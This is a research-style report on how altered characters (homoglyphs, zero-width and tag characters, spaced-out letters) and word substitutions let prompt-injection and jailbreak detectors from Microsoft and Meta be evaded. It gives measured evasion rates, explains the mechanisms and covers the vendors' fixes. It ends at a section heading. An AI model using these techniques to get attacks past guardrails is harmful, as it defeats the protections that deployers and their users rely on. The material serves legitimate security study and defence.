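# Altered characters and word substitutions against prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors: measured evasion rates and vendor fixes

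## What the detectors do, and why altered text can mislead them

Companies that build applications on large language models often put a second, much smaller program in front of the model to screen incoming text. The program is a classifier that gives each piece of text a label, such as "benign" or "malicious", which the application uses to decide whether to pass the text on to the model. Vendors call these programs guardrails, shields or guard models. Here, "detector" means any of them, and "protected model" means the language model that receives the text a detector lets through.

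Detectors screen text for prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection tries to make a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend, for instance through a sentence planted in a web page that the model will summarise. A jailbreak tries to make a model ignore its safety training or its rules. In 2024 and 2025, security firms and academics showed that detectors which flag an attack in ordinary spelling often miss the same attack after someone swaps letters for look-alikes, inserts characters that take up no space, hides the text in an emoji or replaces a few words. The share of altered attacks that a detector labels benign is its evasion rate. Research papers usually call this figure the "attack success rate", which is misleading because an attack that gets past the detector may still fail against the protected model.

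### From incoming text to a verdict

An application can run a detector at more than one point. Microsoft's documentation for Prompt Shields distinguishes the text a user types from the text returned when the model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a mailbox, and developers can scan both. In either case, the detector runs before the protected model processes the text. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of six detectors by researchers at the security firm Mindgard and Lancaster University. The paper outlines a design in which the guardrail also checks the model's answers, but its tests cover the input side.

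The detector first uses a tokenizer, software that cuts the text into tokens, which are often only part of a word. A neural network converts the tokens into long lists of numbers that represent what the text is about, and a final layer condenses these into a score, usually between 0 and 1. In the sample code in *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's current documentation page for its detector, the greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a blunt request to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000.

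A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those that reach a set threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, the share of attacks flagged, but also the false positive rate, the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) tested two freely available detectors at very high thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, and they still flagged 67% and 72% of the benign prompts in the test set. Both researchers work at NVIDIA and were comparing rival products with their own, on data they chose. An attacker only has to bring a prompt's score just below the threshold, so a prompt that starts barely above it needs very little alteration.

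Detectors do not always block the text they flag. Microsoft lets developers choose whether to block a flagged prompt or only annotate it, and the service reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate results. If a developer chooses annotation, perhaps because of too many false alarms, the logs will show detected attacks that still reached the protected model.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

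Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the model card of the company's first detector, distinguishes the two attacks by their mechanism. Prompt injections exploit the way an application joins untrusted text and trusted instructions into one input, so that the model may carry out a command that arrived as data. Jailbreaks try to override the model's own safety features. Meta's example of an injection is an instruction on a website to recommend one product over all others. Nothing in its wording is offensive or forbidden, but it is an attack because it reaches the model through untrusted text.

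Microsoft sorts attacks by who sends them and where they enter. A "user prompt attack" comes from the user, while a "document attack" comes from a third party, inside an email or a file. This mostly matches the division between jailbreaks and prompt injections, since users attempt jailbreaks and third parties plant instructions. But planted text can also contain a jailbreak, and Meta's first detector labels such text as a jailbreak. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary can be ambiguous but test jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, with different sets of prompts.

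The distinction affected how developers used Meta's first detector, which labelled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta advised developers to apply only the jailbreak filter to what users typed, because users legitimately give a model all sorts of commands. It advised using both filters on third-party text, because a web page or an email should not normally contain commands to a language model. The second version has no injection label. According to its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the aim of catching anything that might cause unintended instruction-following had proved "too broad to be useful". The new detector calls a prompt malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. By that definition, the polite product recommendation may well be benign.

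Other vendors' detectors cover different attacks. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector is for prompt injections in English and does not detect jailbreaks. NVIDIA's detector is only for jailbreaks. Evasion rates for two products can therefore refer to different kinds of attack.

### A hosted service, small language classifiers and a classifier over embeddings

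Azure Prompt Shields runs on Microsoft's servers. A developer sends text and gets back true or false, without a score. Testers call such a system black-box because they can see only the verdict. The documentation lists the classes of attack that the service recognises, including role-play, made-up conversations inserted into a prompt, and "encoding attacks", which use character transformations or ciphers to get round a system's rules. Microsoft therefore anticipated altered text, but testing is needed to measure how many kinds the classifier recognises.

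Anyone may download the detectors of Protect AI and Meta, subject to a licence, and run them on an ordinary graphics card. Both companies started with a small language model of the BERT type, which is built to analyse text rather than write it. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on examples labelled as attacks or harmless text until it could tell them apart. Protect AI used DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Meta used the multilingual version of that model, whose core has 86 million, and later added a 22-million-parameter detector that cuts delay and computation by 75%. Vijil, a smaller vendor whose detector Hackett and colleagues also tested, fine-tuned the more recent ModernBERT. These detectors are white-box, meaning that anyone with the files can read the exact score for any input. Defenders can therefore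 inspect a detector and retrain it for their own application, but attackers can also test thousands of variants in private to find ones that score lower.

At NVIDIA, Galinkin and Sablotny first pass the text through an existing embedding model, a network that converts a whole passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In the best-performing version, the list has 768 entries. A random forest then classifies the list. In this older and simpler technique, many decision trees each apply a series of tests to the numbers, and the majority decides. Here there were 100 trees, each at most 20 tests deep. They trained the forest on four fifths of a collection of 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts but left the embedding model unchanged, whereas Protect AI and Meta adjusted the language model itself. Galinkin and Sablotny suspect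 that this difference explains their better results, though they had not tested the idea. Because the forest receives only the embedding and not the text, it cannot detect that an alteration has distorted the embedding.

### Code points, tokens and normalisation

All of these detectors, including the one built on embeddings, first convert characters into tokens, and most of the problems with altered letters start at that step.

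Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software follows, gives every character its own number, called a code point. Letters from different alphabets can look the same but have different code points. For example, the Latin a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic а, which most fonts draw identically, is U+0430. Such pairs are called homoglyphs. If the Latin a in "piano" is replaced with the Cyrillic one, the word still has five code points and looks the same, but a computer treats it as a different string, and a search for "piano" will not find it. Inserting a zero-width space, a character that takes up no visible room, after the a in the original word increases the number of code points to six, but a reader still sees five letters.

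A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, and the tokenizer builds rare ones from fragments. Suppose "piano" has an entry. The ordinary spelling becomes one token, which training has associated with music. The spelling with the Cyrillic letter matches no entry, so the tokenizer might split it into "pi", the Cyrillic letter and "no", none of which is associated with music. Tokenizers split words differently, and some have no entry for an unusual character and replace it with a general marker for "unknown".

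*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) describes what each change does to a model's input. A word containing a homoglyph either has its own rare entry in the model's vocabulary, about which the model has learned little, or becomes the unknown marker. An invisible character between two words adds an unknown marker there, and one inside a word may also split the word into shorter ones. In the paper's simplest demonstration, Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" from English into Russian as "PayPal". After the researchers replaced a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one, it returned "папа", the Russian for "father".

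People hardly notice such changes because they read shapes. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) pointed out that most language software has no built-in information about what characters look like. It treats each character as a separate unit and relates it to others only through what it learned in training. In the paper's experiments, replacing characters with visually similar ones substantially lowered the performance of the best models of the day but affected human readers mildly or not at all.

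*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured how evasion changes with the number of swapped characters. It tested a detector for machine-written text, which is a different task, but the detector is again a small fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. When homoglyphs replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 in each text, 13% of the samples evaded detection. At 20%, 41% did, and replacing more characters did not change that rate. The study attributes the effect to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. For RoBERTa, rare tokens are the likelier cause, because its tokenizer can fall back on single bytes and so rarely needs an unknown-token marker. More than half of the texts remained detectable however many characters were replaced, so garbled tokens do not always produce the verdict an attacker wants.

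The effect also depends on which tokens are altered. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used a program to choose where to place invisible and look-alike characters in the evidence that automatic fact-checkers rely on. The program often chose names and main verbs, which linked the evidence to the claim being checked.

The obvious counter-measure is normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same text to one standard form before any other processing. Unicode defines several of these forms. They can merge a letter and a separately stored accent into one accented character, and the more thorough ones also convert the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting to ordinary ones, so "ｐｉａｎｏ" becomes "piano". They leave the Cyrillic а unchanged because it is a separate letter that Russian text needs. To catch homoglyphs, software needs a separate table of easily confused characters, such as the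 one the Unicode Consortium publishes.

### Where detector and protected model differ

Altered text can evade a detector and still work on the protected model because the two programs process it differently. They may clean the text differently first, they split it into different tokens, and they differ in training and size. An alteration that garbled the text equally for both would gain an attacker nothing, because the detector would pass the text but the model could not interpret it.

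Cleaning is the easiest of these to overlook because it often happens in code outside both programs. An application might send a user's raw text to the detector and strip out invisible characters only later, on the way to the protected model. The detector then scores "piano" in pieces, while the protected model receives the whole word. Stripping invisible characters only from the detector's copy is also risky, because any message written in those characters disappears from that copy and the detector scores only the harmless text that remains. The protected model still receives the original. Retraining the classifier would not fix either problem, because both arise outside it.

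Each tokenizer belongs to a particular model, and its vocabulary reflects the text its makers built it from. Two tokenizers can therefore split the altered "piano" in different places, and one may leave a fragment that still suggests the right word. Meta modified the tokenizer in the second version of its detectors to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. Splitting a word also increases the number of tokens, and detectors can read only so many at once. Meta's take in at most 512 tokens at a time, and the sample code on Protect AI's model card cuts the input off at the same length. Protected models commonly accept far longer inputs, so they can process text that the detector never examined. Meta advises developers to split long inputs into segments and scan them all.

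A detector and the model it protects also differ in their training data and in how much they can infer. Detectors train largely on known attacks and known harmless text, most of it spelled normally. The language models they protect have billions of parameters and have learned from vast amounts of web text, including typing errors, joke spellings, foreign alphabets and encoded strings. These models can often reconstruct a word from its fragments and context, whereas a classifier with 86 million parameters has only a weak signal to work from. Hackett and colleagues consider this mismatch the central risk, because vendors train detectors on different data from the protected model, so a detector may fail on altered text that the model can interpret.

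Microsoft's Prompt Shields relies on that ability in an optional feature called Spotlighting, which rewrites third-party documents in base-64, a standard code that turns text into an unreadable-looking string of letters and digits. The encoding is meant to mark the document as less trustworthy than the user's request. The feature is useful only if the protected model can still use the document's contents. Microsoft warns that answers occasionally mention the encoding unprompted.

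It is harder to establish how much each difference contributes. Hackett and colleagues attribute the varying results of their six detectors to training data and tokenizers, which is plausible, but they tested finished products that differ in every respect at once. Separating the causes would require changing only the tokenizer, or only the training data, of a single detector. When a developer replaces the protected model with a more capable one but keeps the same detector, the new model will probably be able to read more kinds of altered text, while the detector will not.

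### The two conditions of a successful attack

An altered attack succeeds only if the detector passes the text and the protected model can still interpret and follow it. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue page that carries Meta's description of its first detector, gives this as the main argument for using a detector known to be imperfect, since an attacker must get the same prompt past both the detector and the underlying model. The description adds that the elaborate prompts that defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. That is reasonable for unaltered prompts, because an elaborate jailbreak is long and full of telltale phrases. Alteration threatens this advantage because it can hide those phrases from the detector while leaving them readable by the protected model.

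The chance that an altered attack succeeds is the chance that the detector passes it multiplied by the chance that the protected model then complies. In a hypothetical case where the detector passes 80% of altered prompts and the model acts on a quarter of those, 20% of the attacks succeed. Heavy alteration tends to make the detector more likely to miss an attack and the model more likely to misunderstand it. Random characters would evade most detectors, but they would give the model no instructions to follow.

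To comply with an attack that gets past the detector, the protected model has to recover the meaning of the altered text and act on it. It can decode a disguised jailbreak perfectly and still refuse, because its safety training applies to the recovered meaning. With a prompt injection, it may read the planted sentence correctly but treat it as part of the document to be summarised. Detector tests rarely measure either step. Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector labels the altered sample benign. They placed the detectors in front of a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and checked that altered prompts still functioned, but they acknowledge that the effect of alteration on the prompts' efficacy needs more rigorous measurement. Their rates are evidence of how often altered text evades the detector, and give an upper limit on how often the whole attack succeeds.

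### Four families of alteration

Hackett and colleagues tried twelve ways of altering characters and eight automated methods that mostly change words. These twenty methods fall into four families, according to what they change in the text.

| Family | Alterations it includes | The word "piano" after the change | What the protected model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible changes to letters | Look-alike letters, digits for letters, accents, underlining, spaces between letters, wide letters, upside-down or reversed text, dropped letters | "p1ano", "p i a n o" | Recognise a word in an odd spelling |
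| Invisible insertions | Zero-width characters, control characters for direction or deletion | Looks like "piano" but contains extra characters | Disregard what has been added |
| Text hidden in other characters | Emoji smuggling, Unicode tag characters | An emoji, or nothing visible at all | Recover the word from codes that do not display |
| Changed words | Word substitution attacks | "keyboard instrument" | Nothing unusual |

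Homoglyphs belong in the first family because they replace displayed letters, even though readers don't notice a good one. A zero-width character instead leaves every original letter in place and adds something invisible between them. To repair the text, software can often delete an invisible addition without loss, but it has to convert a replaced letter back to the right one.

Emoji smuggling hides text in invisible characters that are attached to an emoji and normally select which version of a symbol appears. Unicode tag characters are an invisible block that mirrors the Latin alphabet, digits and punctuation. For this family, the second condition of success, that the model can still read the text, is the harder one to meet. A person can read "p1ano" without instructions, and a large language model probably can too, but recovering a word from characters that normally carry no words is more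 difficult. A very high evasion rate here may partly reflect that the detector's tokens contain hardly any text to classify.

Word substitution attacks leave characters and tokens intact. A program ranks the words of a prompt by their influence on the classifier's verdict and replaces the most influential ones with words of similar meaning, using the detector's responses as a guide. Cleaning and normalisation have nothing to remove, because the result is ordinary language. The weakness comes only from training, in which the classifier learned to rely on particular words that usually accompany attacks. At least two of the eight methods, DeepWordBug and Pruthi (named after its author), produce misspellings instead. They choose their targets in the same way as the others, but their output resembles that of attacks that visibly change letters.

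Papers don't use standard names for alterations, which matters when comparing their figures. In the 2021 paper by Boucher and colleagues, a "deletion" adds a character and a control code that erases it from the screen, so the reader sees the original text but the model also receives the added characters. In the 2025 paper by Hackett and colleagues, "deletion characters" means that letters are missing at random. Reordering in the 2021 paper stores text in a different order and uses direction codes to display it correctly, while the 2025 paper's version, called "bidirectional text", shows the reader a word that runs backwards.

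### History: "Bad Characters" and its forerunners

Attackers were altering characters before prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors existed. Fraudsters registered a look-alike of paypal.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, in July 2000, and by 2018 the maintainers of the spam filter SpamAssassin were discussing zero-width characters in extortion emails. *Fall of Giants*, published in April 2021, used zero-width characters to attack commercial text classifiers. Two months later, "Bad Characters", by Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot, grouped invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions as one class of attack and tested them on eight language systems, five open and three commercial. A single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could break most models. In one example, a filter for abusive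 language rated an insult 96.8% toxic in its plain form and 8.2% toxic after invisible alteration. Boucher and colleagues tried to make one system fail at a time. An attack on a detector has to make the detector fail while the model directly behind it keeps working, and in 2021 few companies had yet combined the two.

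## Microsoft Azure, 2024: the first tests of Prompt Shields

By the end of 2023 Microsoft was offering that combination on Azure, its cloud service. The first jailbreak detector dates to November 2023, according to *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, the release notes for Microsoft's filtering service. On 28 March, Zarfati (2024) announced the detector's current name, Prompt Shields, and its extension to instructions planted in documents, in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*. Five weeks earlier, Mindgard had noticed that inserting spaces and special characters changed the verdicts of Microsoft's filters. It published its results in an October 2024 blog post, *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*.

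### Two filters in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo

Mindgard tested two filters from the same Microsoft service. Prompt Shields screens for attacks on the model. AI Text Moderation screens for harmful content, such as hate speech, and gives each text a severity score in four categories. Developers who deployed a model through Azure OpenAI got Text Moderation automatically but had to switch on Prompt Shields themselves. Mindgard placed both filters in front of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and attacked them with its own automated testing platform. Mindgard sells that platform, and high evasion rates help to market it.

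Mindgard defined evasion differently for each filter because the filters return different kinds of answer. An altered jailbreak evaded Prompt Shields if the verdict changed from jailbreak to benign, and a hateful post evaded Text Moderation if its severity score fell below 4. A developer who sets Text Moderation to block text at a lower severity would still stop some of the posts that Mindgard counted as evasions.

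Mindgard tested Text Moderation on 1,000 posts from a white supremacist forum, 109 labelled hate speech and 891 benign, and reports a detection accuracy of 90%. That figure probably refers only to the hateful posts, because some alterations later reduced it by 100%, and accuracy over the whole set could fall that far only if the filter also began to flag every benign post. If the figure did cover all the posts, it would mean little, since a filter that labelled everything benign would score 89.1%.

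Mindgard tested Prompt Shields on "a curated set of jailbreak prompts", and the detector flagged 89.03% of them before any alteration. The post does not give the set's size or source, or a false positive rate for Prompt Shields. It also does not report a separate test of prompt injections, the other attack that the product screens for.

Mindgard altered characters in five ways: adding accents, replacing letters with look-alikes, replacing letters with digits, inserting ordinary spaces between letters, and inserting zero-width spaces between letters. It also ran seven word substitution attacks. The post's references list Alzantot, BAE, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug, Pruthi, PWWS and TextFooler, which Hackett and colleagues used again in 2025.

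### What the percentages mean

According to Mindgard, four of the character alterations reduced the detection accuracy of Prompt Shields by 78.24% to 100%, while zero-width characters increased it by 12.32%. Word substitutions reduced it by 5.13% to 12.82%. Mindgard does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the original 89.03%.

Mindgard's figures for the character alterations are probably relative changes rather than percentage points, though Mindgard does not confirm this. Adding 12.32 percentage points to 89.03% would give a detection rate above 100%, and subtracting 100 would give a negative one. Read as a relative change, the zero-width result gives a detection rate of almost exactly 100% (89.03% × 1.1232), which would mean that Prompt Shields flagged every jailbreak in the set. On the same reading, the least effective of the other four alterations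 lowered detection to about 19% (89.03% × (1 − 0.7824)).

| Alteration | Published change | Detection rate if the change is relative | Detection rate if the change is in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Zero-width characters | +12.32% | 100% | 101.4% (impossible) |
| Other characters, smallest effect | −78.24% | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Other characters, largest effect | −100% | 0% | Below zero (impossible) |
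| Word substitution, smallest effect | −5.13% | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| Word substitution, largest effect | −12.82% | 77.6% | 76.2% |

The word substitution figures, 5.13% and 12.82%, may come from a different calculation. They equal 4 and 10 out of 78, rounded to two decimals, and 78 is the number of jailbreaks in the 2025 test by Hackett and colleagues. If Mindgard was already using those prompts, the figures are shares of the whole set and therefore percentage points. But the starting rate of 89.03% cannot come from 78 prompts tested once each. The smallest set that produces it has 155 prompts, so Mindgard may have used one set for characters and another for words. On either reading, detection under word substitution stays between about 76% and 85%.

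A detection rate of 19% corresponds to an evasion rate of about 81%. Prompt Shields had already let through 11% of the jailbreaks in ordinary spelling, so the alteration does not account for all of that evasion. Mindgard gives no figures for how GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to the altered prompts that reached it.

### Why zero-width characters raised detection

Inserting ordinary spaces between letters was one of the four alterations that cut detection by at least 78%, whereas inserting zero-width spaces raised detection. Both can break familiar words into fragments, so fragmentation alone cannot explain the difference.

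Microsoft's service deleting the zero-width characters cannot explain the result either, because the classifier would then have received the original prompts and flagged 89.03% of them again. It also flagged jailbreaks that it had missed without the characters, so the characters themselves must have made it more likely to classify a prompt as an attack.

The most likely reason is that invisible characters are rare. Spaces occur in every sentence, so a classifier doesn't learn to treat them as suspicious, but few people have reason to put an invisible character between the letters of a word. Microsoft (2026) makes a similar point about a phishing campaign in which senders inserted an invisible Unicode tag character into words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. Microsoft notes that such characters are so rare in normal mail that their presence is a strong warning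 sign.

Mindgard does not explain why Prompt Shields has this sensitivity, and outside testers cannot determine the cause from a yes-or-no verdict. Microsoft may have trained the classifier on jailbreaks that contained invisible characters, or added a fixed rule that flags them. The unfamiliar tokens may also have raised the classifier's score by accident.

A detector that treats invisible characters as evidence of an attack may also flag innocent text. Thai and Khmer text, for instance, can contain zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break. Microsoft had a similar problem with email when the first version of its search for tag characters kept matching legitimate messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, because Unicode builds those emojis from tag characters. Mindgard reports no test of benign prompts with zero-width spaces added, so the rise to 100% might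 reflect either better recognition of attacks or a tendency to flag any text that contains a zero-width space.

### How Text Moderation compared

Character alterations reduced Text Moderation's detection by 83.05% to 100%, about the same range as for the four alterations that worked on Prompt Shields. Mindgard gives zero-width characters as an example of an easy way to get past such a content filter. These characters thus seem to have evaded Text Moderation but not Prompt Shields, which suggests that the two filters, though part of the same Microsoft service, did not share a step that cleaned the text first.

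Word substitutions reduced detection by up to 58.49% for Text Moderation, but only up to 12.82% for Prompt Shields. Mindgard does not explain the gap, but the filters' outputs probably contribute to it. Text Moderation returns a severity score, so an attacker's program can keep each word change that lowers the score. With Prompt Shields, the program cannot measure progress until the verdict changes. Length may also matter, since forum posts are usually much shorter than jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks resist word substitution because they are long and complex, so changing one word has less effect.

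### The reports to Microsoft and the promised fixes

Mindgard reported the Text Moderation results to Microsoft on 4 March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged them three days later. AVID's *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the same report date and credits William Hackett and Lewis Birch. Mindgard sent a separate report on Prompt Shields on 6 June. According to Mindgard, Microsoft rated the issue moderate and said upcoming updates would include fixes. The disclosure closed on 18 June.

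Microsoft has not published its reasons for the rating, but its general policy may explain it. In a July 2025 security post, Microsoft (2025) reserves the word "vulnerability" for prompt injections with a security impact, such as leaking a user's data, and describes Prompt Shields as one of several layers of defence. Under that policy, getting past the detector is only a step towards harm. Mindgard warns of exposed confidential information and unauthorised access to internal systems. Both could happen in a badly protected application, but the test measured only whether the filters flagged the prompts.

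Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), a short notice dated 24 June, stated that attackers could "fully evade, or greatly degrade" the classifier but gave no rates. In August, Microsoft moved Prompt Shields from preview to general availability. Microsoft's announcement called it "a robust defense" against prompt injection and did not mention altered characters or Mindgard's reports. SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters* (2024) carried Mindgard's wider announcement on 29 October.

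Mindgard says Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations to reduce the impact of this vulnerability" by October 2024, but it does not describe them or give new detection rates. The claim rests on Mindgard's word alone, though the firm had found the fault itself and so had little reason to exaggerate the repair. Microsoft's release notes up to October 2024 list new features, such as a filter for copied code, but no change to how Prompt Shields handles altered text.

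Microsoft may well have changed the classifier without announcing it. In *Updates to content filtering*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) asked why a prompt that used to trigger a self-harm filter about 60% of the time now passed consistently, although he had changed neither the prompt nor his settings. A volunteer moderator, not a Microsoft employee, replied that the company adjusts these classifiers on its own servers and publishes no detailed log of the changes. Unannounced updates let Microsoft repair a weakness for every customer at once, but customers can learn whether a repair worked, or whether a later update undid it, only by rerunning the same altered prompts.

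Hackett and colleagues report that altered jailbreaks evaded Prompt Shields at an average rate of 60%. They used a wider range of alterations and do not say when they ran the Azure tests, but they made their final disclosures to vendors in April 2025.

### Spotlighting

The main documented addition to Prompt Shields is Spotlighting, which Microsoft lists among its new security features for May 2025. The idea comes from *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Hines and colleagues at Microsoft. Spotlighting changes the appearance of the text in a third-party document and tells the model not to obey instructions in text with that appearance.

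Spotlighting has three versions. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the document. Datamarking inserts a special character between all the words. Encoding, the version that Prompt Shields uses, converts the entire document into a code such as base-64. In its preview announcement, Microsoft reports that Spotlighting reduced the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2% in experiments with GPT models. This rate measures how often the model followed the instructions, whereas Mindgard measured how often a detector missed an attack.

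In June 2026, two years after the paper, Microsoft still described Spotlighting as a preview and left it off by default. Encoded documents use more tokens, which raises developers' costs and can push a large file over the input limit.

Spotlighting leaves altered characters in place. Its base-64 encoding preserves every code point, so a model that decodes the document recovers each look-alike letter and zero-width space. The feature could still help, because the model may decline to follow an altered instruction that the detector missed. But it does not cover text that users type, which the jailbreaks in Mindgard's test represented.

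Google's researchers found that a similar defence relies on the same token-splitting that misleads detectors. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email and warned the model about the marked text. They concluded that this worked mainly by splitting the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to act on it but still able to summarise the email reasonably well. Google's version resembles datamarking more than base-64 encoding, so the explanation may not apply to Microsoft's product.

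### Other changes through 2026

Microsoft's remaining statements about Prompt Shields are general. *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*, from June 2025, says the company regularly adds defences as new types of attack emerge. A Microsoft security post from July 2025 describes a classifier trained on known techniques in several languages and "continually updated". The post also mentions that non-printing Unicode characters can hide instructions from a user, but it does not explain how Prompt Shields treats them. In November 2025 Microsoft previewed another version of the detector. *Protect enterprise generative AI applications with Prompt Shield (Preview)* describes it as part of a network gateway that checks prompts on their way to an AI application, but does not mention altered spelling.

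The closest match in the documentation is still "encoding attacks", but Microsoft's example is a user who asks in ordinary English to talk only in URL encoding, the code that web addresses use for special characters. A classifier could catch that request from its wording and still miss a jailbreak with spaces between all its letters. On another documentation page, *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft warned in 2026 that the detector may not catch every attack and advised developers to add further checks.

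Microsoft's explicit defences against invisible characters are in other products. Defender for Cloud, which monitors customers' systems, has an alert called "ASCII Smuggling prompt injection detected" for instructions written in invisible characters. Microsoft says Defender for Cloud uses signals from Prompt Shields and other sources, so the alert is not evidence that Prompt Shields recognises such text by itself. The team behind Defender for Office 365, the email product in the phishing case, advises stripping or converting invisible characters before filters examine the text and before an AI assistant reads it. Deleting invisible characters would not undo the accents, digits, look-alike letters and ordinary spaces that worked against Prompt Shields in 2024.

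## Meta Prompt Guard: a spacing failure and a redesigned second version

Microsoft keeps Prompt Shields on its own servers, so outside testers could only guess why an alteration worked. In July 2024, Meta released its first detector, Prompt Guard, as a public download alongside its Llama 3.1 language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper on that release, lists the data used to evaluate the detector: attacks like those in the training data, unfamiliar English attacks, machine-translated jailbreaks, and instructions planted in third-party text. The paper does not mention altered spelling in any of them.

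Robust Intelligence, a security firm that is now part of Cisco, examined Prompt Guard's published files the same month. It compared the detector with the general-purpose model Meta had started from and noticed that training had barely changed how the model handled single letters. Its *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (29 July 2024) reported that putting spaces between the letters of a prompt got almost any attack past the detector.

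### The test on 450 prompts

The firm removed the punctuation from 450 test prompts and put spaces between all the letters, so that "piano" would become "p i a n o". Prompt Guard had flagged all 450 in ordinary spelling. After the alteration it flagged one and labelled the other 449 benign, an evasion rate of 99.8%. Cisco, which republished the post, stresses how little effort this took. The same mechanical change worked on nearly every prompt, whereas many attacks on classifiers have to be crafted for each input.

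The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether language models refuse them. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* breaks the 450 prompts down into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. Prompt Guard probably assigned these labels itself, because SORRY-Bench does not sort its requests this way. SC Media's example of a detected injection is a plain question asking for dangerous instructions. It does not try to override anything, and a user could have typed it directly, so by Meta's definitions it is neither an injection nor a jailbreak.

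The perfect score before alteration is therefore partly due to how freely the first version applied its injection label. If the breakdown records the detector's labels, a developer who followed Meta's advice to apply only the jailbreak filter to users' text would have blocked 17 of the 450 unaltered prompts. The test is strong evidence that spacing changes the detector's verdict, but weaker evidence of how many real injections and jailbreaks would get through. The published results include no benign prompts, so they give no false positive rate.

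Robust Intelligence tested whether a protected model could still read such text by giving ChatGPT and Claude a spaced-out request for hidden instructions. According to SC Media, both understood the request but refused it. Large models can therefore read text that Prompt Guard could not, but the firm did not measure how often they would obey it.

### Single letters and fine-tuning

A tokenizer typically turns "p i a n o" into five single-letter tokens. The network represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding, which fine-tuning can adjust. Robust Intelligence measured how much each embedding changed between mDeBERTa-v3-base, the Microsoft model that Meta fine-tuned, and the finished detector.

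The measure was the mean absolute error. If a token's embedding contains the numbers a₁ to aₙ before fine-tuning and b₁ to bₙ afterwards, then

MAE = (|b₁ − a₁| + |b₂ − a₂| + … + |bₙ − aₙ|) / n

A token scores zero if training did not change it. The average score over all shared tokens was below 0.0003. Words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" changed the most, and Robust Intelligence connects "poem" with a known attack built around that word. Single English letters, special characters, emojis and Unicode symbols hardly changed.

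Fine-tuning changes a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs in the training examples. Attacks spelled out letter by letter contain many single letters, so the small changes in those letters' embeddings suggest that Meta's training data included few such attacks. Robust Intelligence inferred from the embeddings that the detector would fail on spaced letters, and the test confirmed it.

That successful prediction does not prove that the unchanged embeddings caused the failure. Embeddings changed very little across the whole vocabulary, so most of what the detector learned is probably in the later layers, which combine the tokens into a verdict. Those layers could learn to recognise an attack from letters with unchanged embeddings if the training data included enough spaced-out attacks. A shortage of such examples would explain both the unchanged embeddings and the wrong verdicts. Retraining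 the detector with spaced-out prompts would have tested this explanation, but Robust Intelligence does not report doing so.

### Cisco's statement that Meta fixed the issue

Robust Intelligence told Meta about the problem, suggested countermeasures and opened an issue on GitHub, where Meta publishes the accompanying code. SC Media reported at the time that Meta had acknowledged the flaw and was working on a fix. Cisco now states in its version of the post that Meta "acknowledged the issue and fixed it".

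Cisco does not describe the fix or report rerunning the 450 prompts. Meta probably did change something, since Cisco sells a competing product, AI Defense, and had little commercial reason to credit Meta with a fix that never happened. But Cisco does not say whether Meta changed the classifier or only the code around it.

DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard*, documentation for a separate software project that uses Meta's detector, describes a "hotfix" that removes inserted spaces before the classifier processes the text. A developer who loads only the classifier would not get such a repair. The repair also leaves the classifier as weak as before against other alterations that break words into unfamiliar tokens, and Hackett and colleagues found in 2025 that altered text could still get past the first version.

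Meta's *Prompt Guard* page now advises developers to migrate to the second version. The first is still available, and its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has shown about 4.5 million downloads. That count covers an unstated period and may include automated downloads, so it is a poor guide to how many applications still depend on the first version.

### The design of Prompt Guard 2

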